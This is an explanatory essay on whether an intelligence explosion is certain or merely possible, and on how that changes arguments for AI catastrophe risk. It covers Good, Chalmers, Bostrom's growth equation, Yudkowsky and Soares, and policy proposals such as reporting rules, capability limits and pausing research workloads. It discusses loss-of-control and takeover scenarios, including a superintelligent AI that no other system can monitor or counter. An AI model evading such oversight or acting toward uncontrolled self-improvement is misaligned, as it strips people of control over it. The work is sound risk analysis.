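# Whether an intelligence explosion is certain or only possible, and what that changes in arguments about AI risk

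## What the argument says, and what "possible" and "certain" mean in it

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress, with AI systems that improve AI as its engine. The statistician I. J. Good described one in 1965, and the idea now sits in the middle of many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Stripped down, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems will match human researchers at the work of building AI.
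2. Those systems will then improve AI rapidly, each generation helping to build a better one, until AI far surpasses people.
3. People will find the result hard to control.
4. So a catastrophe is likely.

Careful versions of the argument have a weaker conclusion than the last line. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, advise readers to take such arguments as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". They also find little consensus. Some writers think human extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI, some think catastrophe is unlikely but the risk is worth reducing, and some doubt that the risk is even that large.

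The first step now seems much less strange than it once did. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how human-level AI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. They may miss that target, but AI already does some of the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that at the AI company Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI did on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. The group, which includes academics and staff of the leading AI companies, expects AI to automate most AI research within a few years. Much then depends on the second step, and on how strongly people claim it.

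### The terms

Chan and colleagues suggest a rough threshold, under which progress counts as an intelligence explosion when advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. They concentrate on a software-driven explosion, which requires better software but no increase in computing hardware or human researchers. Software matters most in the near term because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

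Superintelligence is a level of AI capability far above any human's across nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires a system to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. An intelligence explosion is a process, and it could occur without producing superintelligence if progress accelerated sharply but stalled below that level. AI could also reach superintelligence slowly, without an explosion.

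An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Existential Risk* gives it in nearly those terms. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild everything would not count. However, Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several rival definitions and finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to.

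The remaining terms come from the theory of rational belief. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences in a claim and in its denial should add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates why with a person who has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, and who treats those numbers as fair betting prices. This person will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the person spends $105 to get $100 back.

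A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. A doctor may think that a disease kills nearly everyone who has it and also that a particular patient almost certainly does not have it. In the same way, someone can believe that an intelligence explosion would very probably end in disaster but has only a tiny chance of happening.

### Four things "possible" and "certain" can mean

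People who say that an intelligence explosion "could happen" may mean several things, some of which are far easier to defend than others.

The weakest sense of "possible" is that no law of logic or physics forbids an intelligence explosion. In some mathematical models, speed and intelligence climb to infinity within a finite time, but Chalmers grants that relativity, quantum mechanics or a finite supply of energy would prevent that. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is unsure whether anyone working in the field expects it; researchers typically assume that the model will stop matching reality before then. Physics seems to allow a milder version, in which AI goes far beyond human ability and then levels off. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits of information processing. That is plausible, but it settles very little about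 whether an explosion will happen, because physics also permits many things that never happen.

A somewhat stronger claim is that present evidence does not rule out an explosion. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains that it depends on what a body of information rules out, rather than on what the laws of nature rule out. Chan and colleagues make a claim of this kind when they conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to a software-driven explosion, consistent with the existing evidence, which they call preliminary and in places mixed.

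Whether something is possible "for all we know" depends on whose evidence counts. The same encyclopedia entry retells a case from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and announces that a wreck may lie in a particular bay. Nobody aboard knows otherwise, but a careful reading of the log would have put the wreck at least thirty miles further south. Many people feel that the mate said something false, because the information was there to check. Similarly, Chan and colleagues point out that much of the data that would show whether an intelligence explosion is likely exists only inside the companies that are automating their research. An outsider who says "for all we know, it could happen" may therefore be right given what outsiders know, but wrong given what the companies' records would show.

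Calling an intelligence explosion epistemically possible also doesn't specify how probable it is. On one account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim is possible when its probability, given what a person knows, is at or above some threshold. Two people can therefore agree that an explosion is possible when one gives it a 3% probability and the other 90%.

The next claim is that an explosion is likely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it "would probably" speed up technology so much that decades of progress fit into a few years or even months. Their sentence covers technology in general, which is broader than progress in AI, but it clearly asserts a probability, which evidence can raise or lower.

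Certainty is the strongest claim. Good wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine existed there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Taken literally, certainty is a credence of 1, which is odd for a forecast. Under the usual rule for learning from evidence, a person drops the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up the rest in proportion. A possibility that starts at zero stays at zero, so a person with a credence of exactly 1 in an explosion could never come to doubt it by that rule. Most people who call the step certain presumably mean something like 95% or 99%, and the difference from 100% rarely matters to the arithmetic.

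### "There will be" and "there will be, if"

Good's "unquestionably" applies only if someone first builds the machine. Chalmers separates the two claims. One premise is "There will be AI+", meaning AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Another is "If there is AI+, there will be AI++", meaning superintelligence. Chalmers also adds the words "absent defeaters", to allow for a war that wrecks the technology or a decision not to continue.

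People who are confident of the conditional claim can easily talk as if they were equally confident of the plain one. Suppose someone is 90% sure that an explosion would follow if AI could do AI research unaided, and gives AI a 50% chance of ever getting that far. If an explosion can't happen any other way, they give it a 45% chance overall, which is half of what a listener would assume after hearing only "I'm 90% sure."

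Evidence that companies will be slow to automate their research lowers the chance that an explosion happens at all, but it would be the reverse mistake to conclude that automation, once complete, would not produce one.

### A possible premise yields a possible conclusion

In the argument's favor, we can assume it is certain that AI will match human researchers and that, if an explosion comes, nobody will control the result and catastrophe will follow. The only weak premise left is that an explosion is possible.

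If an intelligence explosion is only possible, the argument shows only that a catastrophe is possible. The premises still allow a future without an explosion, and the argument gives no reason to expect disaster in that future. If the explosion has a 2% chance, the argument supports a 2% chance of catastrophe, even if the other premises are certain. Bales and colleagues note that Chalmers and Bostrom, who wrote the two longest philosophical treatments, both recognise that recursive improvement can be possible and still never occur.

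The conclusion also holds only in the sense of "possible" used in the premise. Someone who has shown only that physics permits an explosion has shown, at most, that physics permits the catastrophe. It is a mistake to defend the premise in the weak sense, by arguing that no law of nature rules out an explosion, and then draw a conclusion that needs the strong sense. Critics can also make a mistake by showing that an explosion is less than certain and then treating its probability as negligible.

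Even less follows when more than one premise is merely possible, because premises that are each possible on their own may not be possible together. For example, a friend might be in Paris tonight and might instead be in Rome, but cannot be in both at once.

### Putting numbers in

To get beyond "possible", the argument needs probabilities. Write E for an intelligence explosion and D for an existential catastrophe. Either an explosion happens or it doesn't, so D can come about in two ways, with E or without it, and the total risk is the sum of the two:

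**P(D) = P(D|E)P(E) + P(D|not E)P(not E)**

- P(E) is the credence that an explosion will happen.
- P(not E) is the credence that it won't, which is 1 minus P(E).
- P(D|E) is the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that an explosion happens.
- P(D|not E) is the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that none does.

Mathematicians call this the law of total probability. The textbook section *Law of Total Probability* compares it to finding the area of forest in a country by adding up the forest in each province. A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the result as a weighted average, which may be more useful here. The law averages the two conditional risks, using the chances of E and of not-E as weights.

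Take a P(D|E) of 30% and a P(D|not E) of 5%. These are numbers for the sake of the sum and estimate nothing.

- If E is certain, the risk is 30% × 1 + 5% × 0 = 30%.
- If E has a 50% chance, it is 30% × 0.5 + 5% × 0.5 = 17.5%.
- If E has a 10% chance, it is 30% × 0.1 + 5% × 0.9 = 7.5%.

Going from "certain" to "even odds" removes a good part of the risk but leaves a lot of it. In the last case, 4.5 of the 7.5 points come from futures with no explosion, so a person with those credences who worried only about explosions would be ignoring more than half of the risk.

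With a little rearranging, the same formula reads P(D) = P(D|not E) + P(E) × [P(D|E) − P(D|not E)]. In the example that is 5% plus 25 percentage points times the chance of E, so each extra ten points of credence in an explosion adds 2.5 points of risk. The bracket does all the work. Certainty about E matters only as far as P(D|E) and P(D|not E) differ, as a few other pairs of numbers make plain:

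| Risk with an explosion | Risk without one | Total if E is certain | Total if E has a 50% chance | Total if E has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 25% | 30% | 27.5% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 1% | 90% | 45.5% | 9.9% |

Someone who accepts the numbers in the middle row has little reason to argue about whether an explosion is certain, but for someone who accepts those in the bottom row, the conclusion about AI risk depends almost entirely on it.

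The formula also shows that calling E "possible" does little to narrow the estimate of risk. Someone who accepts the 30% and the 5% but says only that E is possible has placed the risk somewhere between 5% and 30%.

"Not E" covers every future without an intelligence explosion, not only those in which AI stops improving. AI might never learn to do research well, or governments might hold it back. Even if AI helps to build AI, Ord allows that progress may only speed up by some multiple, or that the gains may quickly fizzle out. P(D|not E) is an average over all these futures, and some are much more dangerous than others. E itself is vaguely defined, and Chan and colleagues call a precise definition "tricky" and leave it to future work. A looser definition includes milder accelerations, which raises P(E) and probably lowers P(D|E). Two people's estimates of P(E) are comparable only if they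 define E in roughly the same way.

Many warnings about AI are claims about the total, P(D), and don't require certainty about either route to it. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to take off relatively gradually, warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Someone could reach a judgement like that whichever route accounts for most of their P(D).

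Writers on AI risk take four main views of E: that it is close to certain once AI matches human researchers, that a real possibility of it is reason enough to prepare, that the case for it is too weak to rely on heavily, and that AI could cause a catastrophe without it. They disagree about how likely E is, how much it would raise the risk, and how to combine probabilities when an argument depends on several uncertain premises all being true.

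## The view that an explosion follows once AI matches human researchers

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few sentences long, and much of the later work fills in what it leaves out. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher who criticises the idea, counts Good, Chalmers and Bostrom among its defenders. Chalmers and Bostrom argue more carefully than Good did and reach less certain conclusions.

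### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers spells out a step that Good left implicit. If people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. It can design a better machine than that, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to each successor.

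Much of Good's argument follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He didn't have to show that AI would become skilled at designing AI, because a machine without that skill would not have counted as ultraintelligent. The definition also requires much more than matching human researchers, so the argument gives no direct reason to expect an explosion from AI that is only as good as they are. And the argument covers only what each machine could do. A machine might never get the chance to design a successor, or each successor might improve on the last by a smaller and smaller margin.

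In an earlier piece, Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then building one with that of a human baby at many times the cost, and then, for a small percentage more, one at the level of the baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be "an explosive development in science". Because the step from an ordinary baby to Newton would add little to the cost, AI would move quickly through the human range.

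Good put the probability of an intelligence explosion, given an ultraintelligent machine, at practically 1, but he left open the probability that the explosion would be catastrophic. He thought that the survival of humanity depended on building such a machine early, a line that appears in organism.earth's collection of quotes from Irving John Good. His best-known passage calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, and many quotations stop there. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* prints the rest of the sentence, which adds that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That forecast was wrong, but it isn't evidence against his claim that an explosion would follow once someone built one.

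Applying Good's reasoning to teaching tests whether it works as it stands. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers recalls a teacher in a Berkeley audience who pointed out that teaching teachers is itself a kind of teaching. A superteacher, meaning one who surpasses every existing teacher, could therefore teach even better teachers, and there would then "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Almost nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests two reasons the parody may fail: people may not know how to produce a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Good's argument needs people to be able to build the first machine that surpasses them, and it needs gains in a machine's intelligence to carry over to the machines it designs. He defended neither claim in his famous passage.

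### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that anyone who rejects it has to say which part is wrong. It has three premises:

- **Equivalence:** there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
- **Extension:** if there is such AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI of that kind, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence.

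Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters" and deliberately sets loose time limits. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps. These limits make the premises easier to defend but weaken the conclusion, since a slow rise to superintelligence over thirty years would satisfy the amplification premise without an explosion.

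Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would be a human-level AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected to the argument from evolution because intelligence may evolve on only a tiny number of planets. Anyone who asks how hard it is to produce intelligence is necessarily on one of them, so evolution's success here may be little evidence of the difficulty. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers still takes the argument seriously but now rests the premise mainly on brain simulation. This matters less for present-day AI than it did, since companies are trying to reach human-level AI by training models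 rather than by copying a brain.

The extension premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning looks much more extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run the learning for longer. The extension premise has held up better than the rest of Chalmers's case. Anyone who denies it would have to hold that human intelligence happens to be close to a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what people can build.

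### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise describes the explosion itself. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a machine 10% more intelligent than any its designer could have made. Each generation is then more intelligent than the last by at least some fixed amount, so enough generations lead to superintelligence.

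Suppose that superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example. If each generation of AI improves on the last by 10%, 49 generations are enough to reach it. Now suppose that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they raise AI's intelligence by only about 21%. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so someone who saw one AI system build a slightly better one could not tell which series would follow.

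The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the objection about shrinking gains in response to the 2010 article. Chalmers replies that McDermott overlooked a definition that sets a minimum step, so a series of shrinking steps doesn't qualify. That is logically correct, but it moves the disagreement to whether each machine can produce a successor that is better by the minimum step. Chalmers agrees that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this question, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

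Chalmers's brief positive case for the thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing comparable. The example is suggestive, but it compares two people working on a problem that was ready for someone to solve, and it doesn't show that later problems will be as easy to solve. As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if intelligence stopped rising not far above the human level, machines could still run faster and in greater numbers. A being that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years would be far beyond any human, though perhaps not as far as a human is beyond a mouse.

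The thesis also does not imply that progress will be fast. Those 49 generations would take more than 24 years if each lasted six months. To get a rapid explosion, Chalmers also assumes that the machines run on much faster hardware than the brain, which shortens the later generations.

A more awkward problem is what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers admits that if the thesis holds on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, such as a logarithmic one. Ord gives an example from chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual measure. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

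Chalmers avoids the problem by talking about particular abilities instead of "intelligence". The argument then needs only an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as skill at programming AI, and other abilities that rise along with it. This change is useful, but it raises another problem, because AI might become enormously better at programming AI without becoming equally good at science, persuasion or war. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion interesting, but he regards the extent to which they would as an open question.

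### Defeaters and the size of the claim

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. He divides defeaters into unfavourable circumstances, such as wars and resource shortages, and a lack of motivation. An AI more intelligent than any human might lack the motivation because it worked out that creating a successor was against its interests, or because its designers had made it unwilling to try.

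The definition of a defeater is narrower than "anything that prevents an explosion", which would have made the conclusion empty. If each generation of AI improves on the last by less and less, that is not a defeater, because it means the capacity was never there and the proportionality thesis is false. Chalmers concedes that resource limits are a borderline case. A shortage of computer chips could be described either as a bad circumstance or as part of what makes AI hard to improve.

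Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely kind of defeater, though he doesn't think it obvious that there will be any. He asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether their government might block such AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. One conversation is weak evidence, but the pressure they described could make an agreed halt difficult.

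He therefore concludes that there will be superintelligence within a few centuries unless something stops people or machines from building it. He doesn't say how likely such an obstacle is, but his credence in human-level AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half". If an explosion requires human-level AI first, his credence in an explosion by 2100 could not have been higher than that, however sure he was of the later steps. He also wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, which looks cautious now that Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. A higher probability of human-level AI raises the chance of an explosion, but it doesn't make the proportionality thesis any less uncertain.

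The commentators were also divided. By Chalmers's count of the 26 responses, about four endorsed the claim that an explosion is likely, about eleven leaned that way or were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it outright. In his reply, he says he has no conclusive argument that superintelligence is even possible, though he still doubts that human brains are near the limit of possible intelligence.

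### Bostrom's growth model

Chalmers's argument contains almost nothing about speed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) approaches the question with a simple equation:

**rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of improvement**

Bostrom calls the difficulty of improving a system "recalcitrance". Design effort comes from the people working on the system, from the rest of the world and, as the system becomes more capable, from the system itself. The crossover, in Bostrom's terms, is the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined. This need not happen when AI matches a human researcher. One machine as good as one researcher adds little to a field that employs thousands, but it may add a great deal if people can copy it cheaply.

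Bostrom expects effort to grow during the transition, because a promising project attracts money and people, and the system itself then contributes to the work. He finds the difficulty of improving the system harder to predict, but sees several reasons why it might be low around the human level. Developers could buy more computers and run more copies, and the software might still have easy improvements left. The human range may also be narrower than it looks to humans. Bostrom takes this idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a village idiot and Einstein are very close together on the scale of possible minds. If so, AI could seem stupid for a long time and then pass through the average human level very quickly.

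Another of Bostrom's reasons is now much weaker. He imagined a machine that reached roughly human ability while knowing little, then read the entire Library of Congress within weeks. But developers already train AI on a significant part of all human knowledge, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), so it would not get a sudden boost from reading a library once it reached human ability.

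Bostrom illustrates his equation with an example. He assumes that people supply a constant amount of effort, and that this has been doubling the system's capability every 18 months. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if the same effort adds twice as much when the system is twice as capable, which means that the difficulty of improvement falls in inverse proportion to capability. He then supposes that the system starts to contribute effort of its own, in proportion to its capability.

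Write I for the system's capability and set the outside effort to 1. Choose the units so that I is also 1 at the crossover, where the two contributions are equal. Total effort is 1 + I. Dividing by a difficulty proportional to 1/I gives

**dI/dt = kI(1 + I), with k = ln 2 / 18 per month.**

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability grows. The value of k is chosen so that capability doubles every 18 months when the only effort is the outside effort of 1.

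To solve the equation, move everything involving I to one side. Since 1/[I(1 + I)] equals 1/I − 1/(1 + I), integrating both sides gives ln[I/(1 + I)] = kt plus a constant, where t is the number of months since the crossover. At the crossover I = 1, so I/(1 + I) starts at one half, and from there it grows as ½ × 2^(t/18). Rearranging gives

**I = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18)).**

Capability reaches 2 when 2^(t/18) = 4/3, after about 7.5 months. The next doubling takes 4.7 months, the one after that 2.7 and the next 1.5. Capability has grown a thousandfold after 17.97 months. At 18 months, when the outside researchers alone would have achieved a single doubling, the denominator is zero and capability is infinite.

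The divergence requires both that improvement keeps getting easier as the system improves and that the system adds its own growing effort. With falling difficulty and constant outside effort, capability doubles every 18 months forever. With growing effort and constant difficulty, growth is also only exponential, a contrast that *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* draws in a reworking of Bostrom's model. The cases in the table have the same starting speed and the same feedback from the system's own work, and differ only in what happens to the difficulty after the crossover.

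| Difficulty as capability grows | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15 months | more than 2,000 years |

In every row, AI does nearly all of the research by the end. Someone can therefore be certain that AI will take over AI research without knowing whether an explosion will follow. The times to the first doubling are also fairly close together, so an early burst of progress would be weak evidence about what comes later.

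Bostrom based the 18 months on the historical pace of computing, including Moore's law, under which computing power per dollar has long doubled roughly every 18 months. But that pace implies falling difficulty only if the effort behind it was roughly constant, and Ord notes that Moore's law has required increasing amounts of labour and capital. If effort grew as fast as capability, the same steady doubling implies constant difficulty, which is the middle row, and if effort grew faster, difficulty was rising. Measurements of the returns to AI research bear directly on this question, but they were made after Bostrom's book.

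Ord raises another problem with the literal infinity in Bostrom's equation. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately contributed to further gains. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. If there is any minimum time for this cycle, only a finite number of cycles fit into 18 months, and capability at the end is finite too. Growth can still be faster than exponential, so this doesn't rule out an explosion.

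Bostrom didn't expect a literal infinity either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defends him against the charge of taking his equations too seriously, pointing out that he calls them "intended for illustration only". Bostrom thinks the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, but that a slow passage, over decades or centuries, can't be ruled out.

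### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, are among the best-known pessimists about AI. They expect an intelligence explosion, though their case doesn't depend on one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes AI building smarter AI in a feedback cycle as "a possibility and indeed an expectation", once AI is good enough to contribute substantially to the work. They don't know what that would require. It might take a machine smarter than any human, or many less intelligent machines running for a long time. Physical limits don't reassure them. They point out that a supernova is also finite, but still hot enough to vaporise nearby planets.

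They expect a sudden change because feedback often has a threshold. In a lump of uranium, if each neutron leads to the release of slightly less than one further neutron on average, the reaction dies out. Adding a little more uranium can raise that average slightly above one, and the reaction then grows exponentially, though the underlying physics hasn't changed. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the book's companion website, uses this comparison to warn against taking comfort from smooth progress. It also points to human brains, which are three or four times larger than those of chimpanzees but similar in their gross anatomy. The page says that nobody knows where AI's thresholds are. These comparisons are good evidence that gradual changes can have abrupt effects, but they can't show that AI research has a threshold of the same kind.

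Yudkowsky and Soares think it "decently likely" that AI will improve itself to superintelligence at unprecedented speed, but they write on the same page that their argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on this. It requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. They use the possibility of a rapid rise to argue for acting soon, since people might have little time left once AI had visibly caught up with them.

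In terms of the formula for total risk, they hold that catastrophe is close to certain whether superintelligence arrives by an explosion or gradually, so moving probability from one route to the other barely changes the total. The prospect of an explosion raises their total mainly by making it more likely that AI reaches superintelligence at all.

Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, disputes that their argument can do without rapid self-improvement so easily. They picture a single superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and the review says this picture comes from beliefs about how such an AI would arise, which the book hardly defends. The objection has some force. If several companies' systems improved slowly and side by side, some of them might help keep the others in check, and it would take a separate argument to show that this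 fails.

### What the view treats as certain

Only Good is certain that an explosion would follow, and only if someone builds a machine far better than people at everything, including designing machines. Chalmers claims a prima facie case that several important abilities will explode if there are no defeaters. Bostrom calls a fast or moderately fast transition likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares think rapid self-improvement is decently likely.

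An intelligence explosion follows almost as a matter of arithmetic if AI can do all of AI research at least as well as people, nothing stops it from doing so, each gain in ability keeps bringing at least a proportionate gain in the next design, and the generations follow one another quickly. Good gave fewer conditions. AI that matches human researchers satisfies only the first of these four conditions.

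## The view that a real possibility is enough reason to act

Before he offers any argument that an intelligence explosion will happen, Chalmers writes that if there is "even a small chance" of one, people would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether they can influence the outcome. His reason is that the stakes are so large, ranging from a cure for every known disease to an end to the human race. Someone could therefore agree with him here while rejecting all three premises of his later argument as unproven.

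The remark is only a case for thinking, though, which takes so little effort that a small chance of something enormous easily justifies it. A small chance may not be enough to justify a government making companies open their records or stopping them from training new systems, because those measures impose real burdens.

### From a coherent pathway to urgent attention

The most prominent recent argument of this kind is the paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything. Their argument has roughly these steps:

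1. AI is doing a growing share of AI research and may do all of it within a few years.
2. There is a coherent pathway from there to an intelligence explosion, consistent with the existing evidence.
3. An explosion could bring great benefits forward by years or decades, but it could also make advanced AI much more dangerous, with human extinction as the extreme case.
4. Progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare before one starts.
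5. Policymakers should therefore give the matter urgent attention now.

The group does not claim in any of the first four steps that an explosion is likely. It is also cautious about the consequences. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time. Even superhuman AI might have to wait for slow experiments and new supply chains, and it could speed up safety research too. The group still concludes that the possibility of severe impacts is "significant enough to warrant urgent attention".

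Summaries easily lose this caution. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) first reports that, according to the paper, self-improving AI "will create" an intelligence explosion, and then that the paper considers one far from certain. Only the second version is accurate, and the argument for acting requires only that an explosion be a real possibility.

The fourth step explains the urgency. Conclusive evidence might arrive only once the explosion had started, and legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build. Waiting for better evidence, which is often sensible when a danger is merely possible, could therefore leave too little time to prepare. Bengio makes the same point about treaties and regulators in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. This is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it doesn't show that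 the benefits of any particular measure outweigh its drawbacks.

### What the group wants governments to do

Chan and colleagues first recommend that governments find out what is happening inside AI companies by requiring standard reports on how much of the research AI performs, how fast the technology is improving, what is slowing it down, and any incidents involving internal systems. Outside evaluators might also test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. The stronger rules would apply mainly to companies whose AI is among the most capable at research.

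They next recommend developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could make further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or limit how much AI's capabilities may increase in a given period. Governments could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular research workloads, and could require companies to test some systems on isolated networks. The group also wants countries to share information about incidents, run war games and develop tools for checking compliance with any future agreement.

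The remaining recommendation is to prepare society to adapt. This includes emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control over AI, legal safeguards on governments' own use of AI, and better medical defences against biological attacks.

Some of these measures are far more burdensome than others. A war game might occupy some officials for a week, while a limit on capabilities could delay medical treatments for millions of people. The group wants governments to make preparations and activate them as evidence emerges. It doesn't call for an immediate halt to AI development.

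### The missing premise

Chan and colleagues don't say how probable a catastrophe must be before their measures are worth adopting. The argument needs some answer to this, because a small enough possibility wouldn't justify an expensive measure. A standard way to get one is to compare the expected benefit of a measure with its cost. Four quantities matter:

- p is the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the measure.
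- f is the fraction of that risk that the measure removes.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- C is the cost of the measure.

Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the probability of catastrophe falls to p × (1 − f), so the expected loss falls by p × f × L. The measure is worth taking if this saving exceeds its cost:

**p × f × L > C, which is the same as p > C / (f × L).**

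Suppose that a measure costs 0.1% of the loss a catastrophe would cause and removes 10% of the risk. The measure is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1% ÷ 10%, which is 1%. Someone who is 98% confident that there will be no catastrophe should still take it, because a 2% probability of catastrophe is twice that threshold.

Often f is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Nobody has ever tried out a reporting rule on an intelligence explosion.

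Governments already make calculations like this for road safety and pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this heavily, to $646 billion, because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade. On these numbers, the package would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

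The 0.1 points is a judgement that they illustrate but don't derive. Most of the money would go to defences against pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. At the same prices, though, spending $10 billion on this work would be worthwhile if it had just a one in 65,000 chance of preventing such a catastrophe. It's hard to be confident that a well-run programme would have a smaller chance than that, unless one thinks the risk itself is minute.

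Some published estimates are much larger. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an imagined planner who wants the best for society would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to escape a risk of about 1%. But this assumes that the sacrifice makes the good outcome certain, so f is 100%, and no measure that governments are considering comes close to that.

### The probability of catastrophe, not of an explosion

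The p in the rule is the probability of the catastrophe, but after a long argument about how likely an explosion is, it's easy to use the probability of the explosion instead. Suppose an explosion has a 20% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. It then contributes 20% × 10% = 2% to p, which is twice what the measure with a 1% threshold needs. Someone who used 20% by mistake would think p was twenty times the threshold, and would also accept far more expensive measures that should fail.

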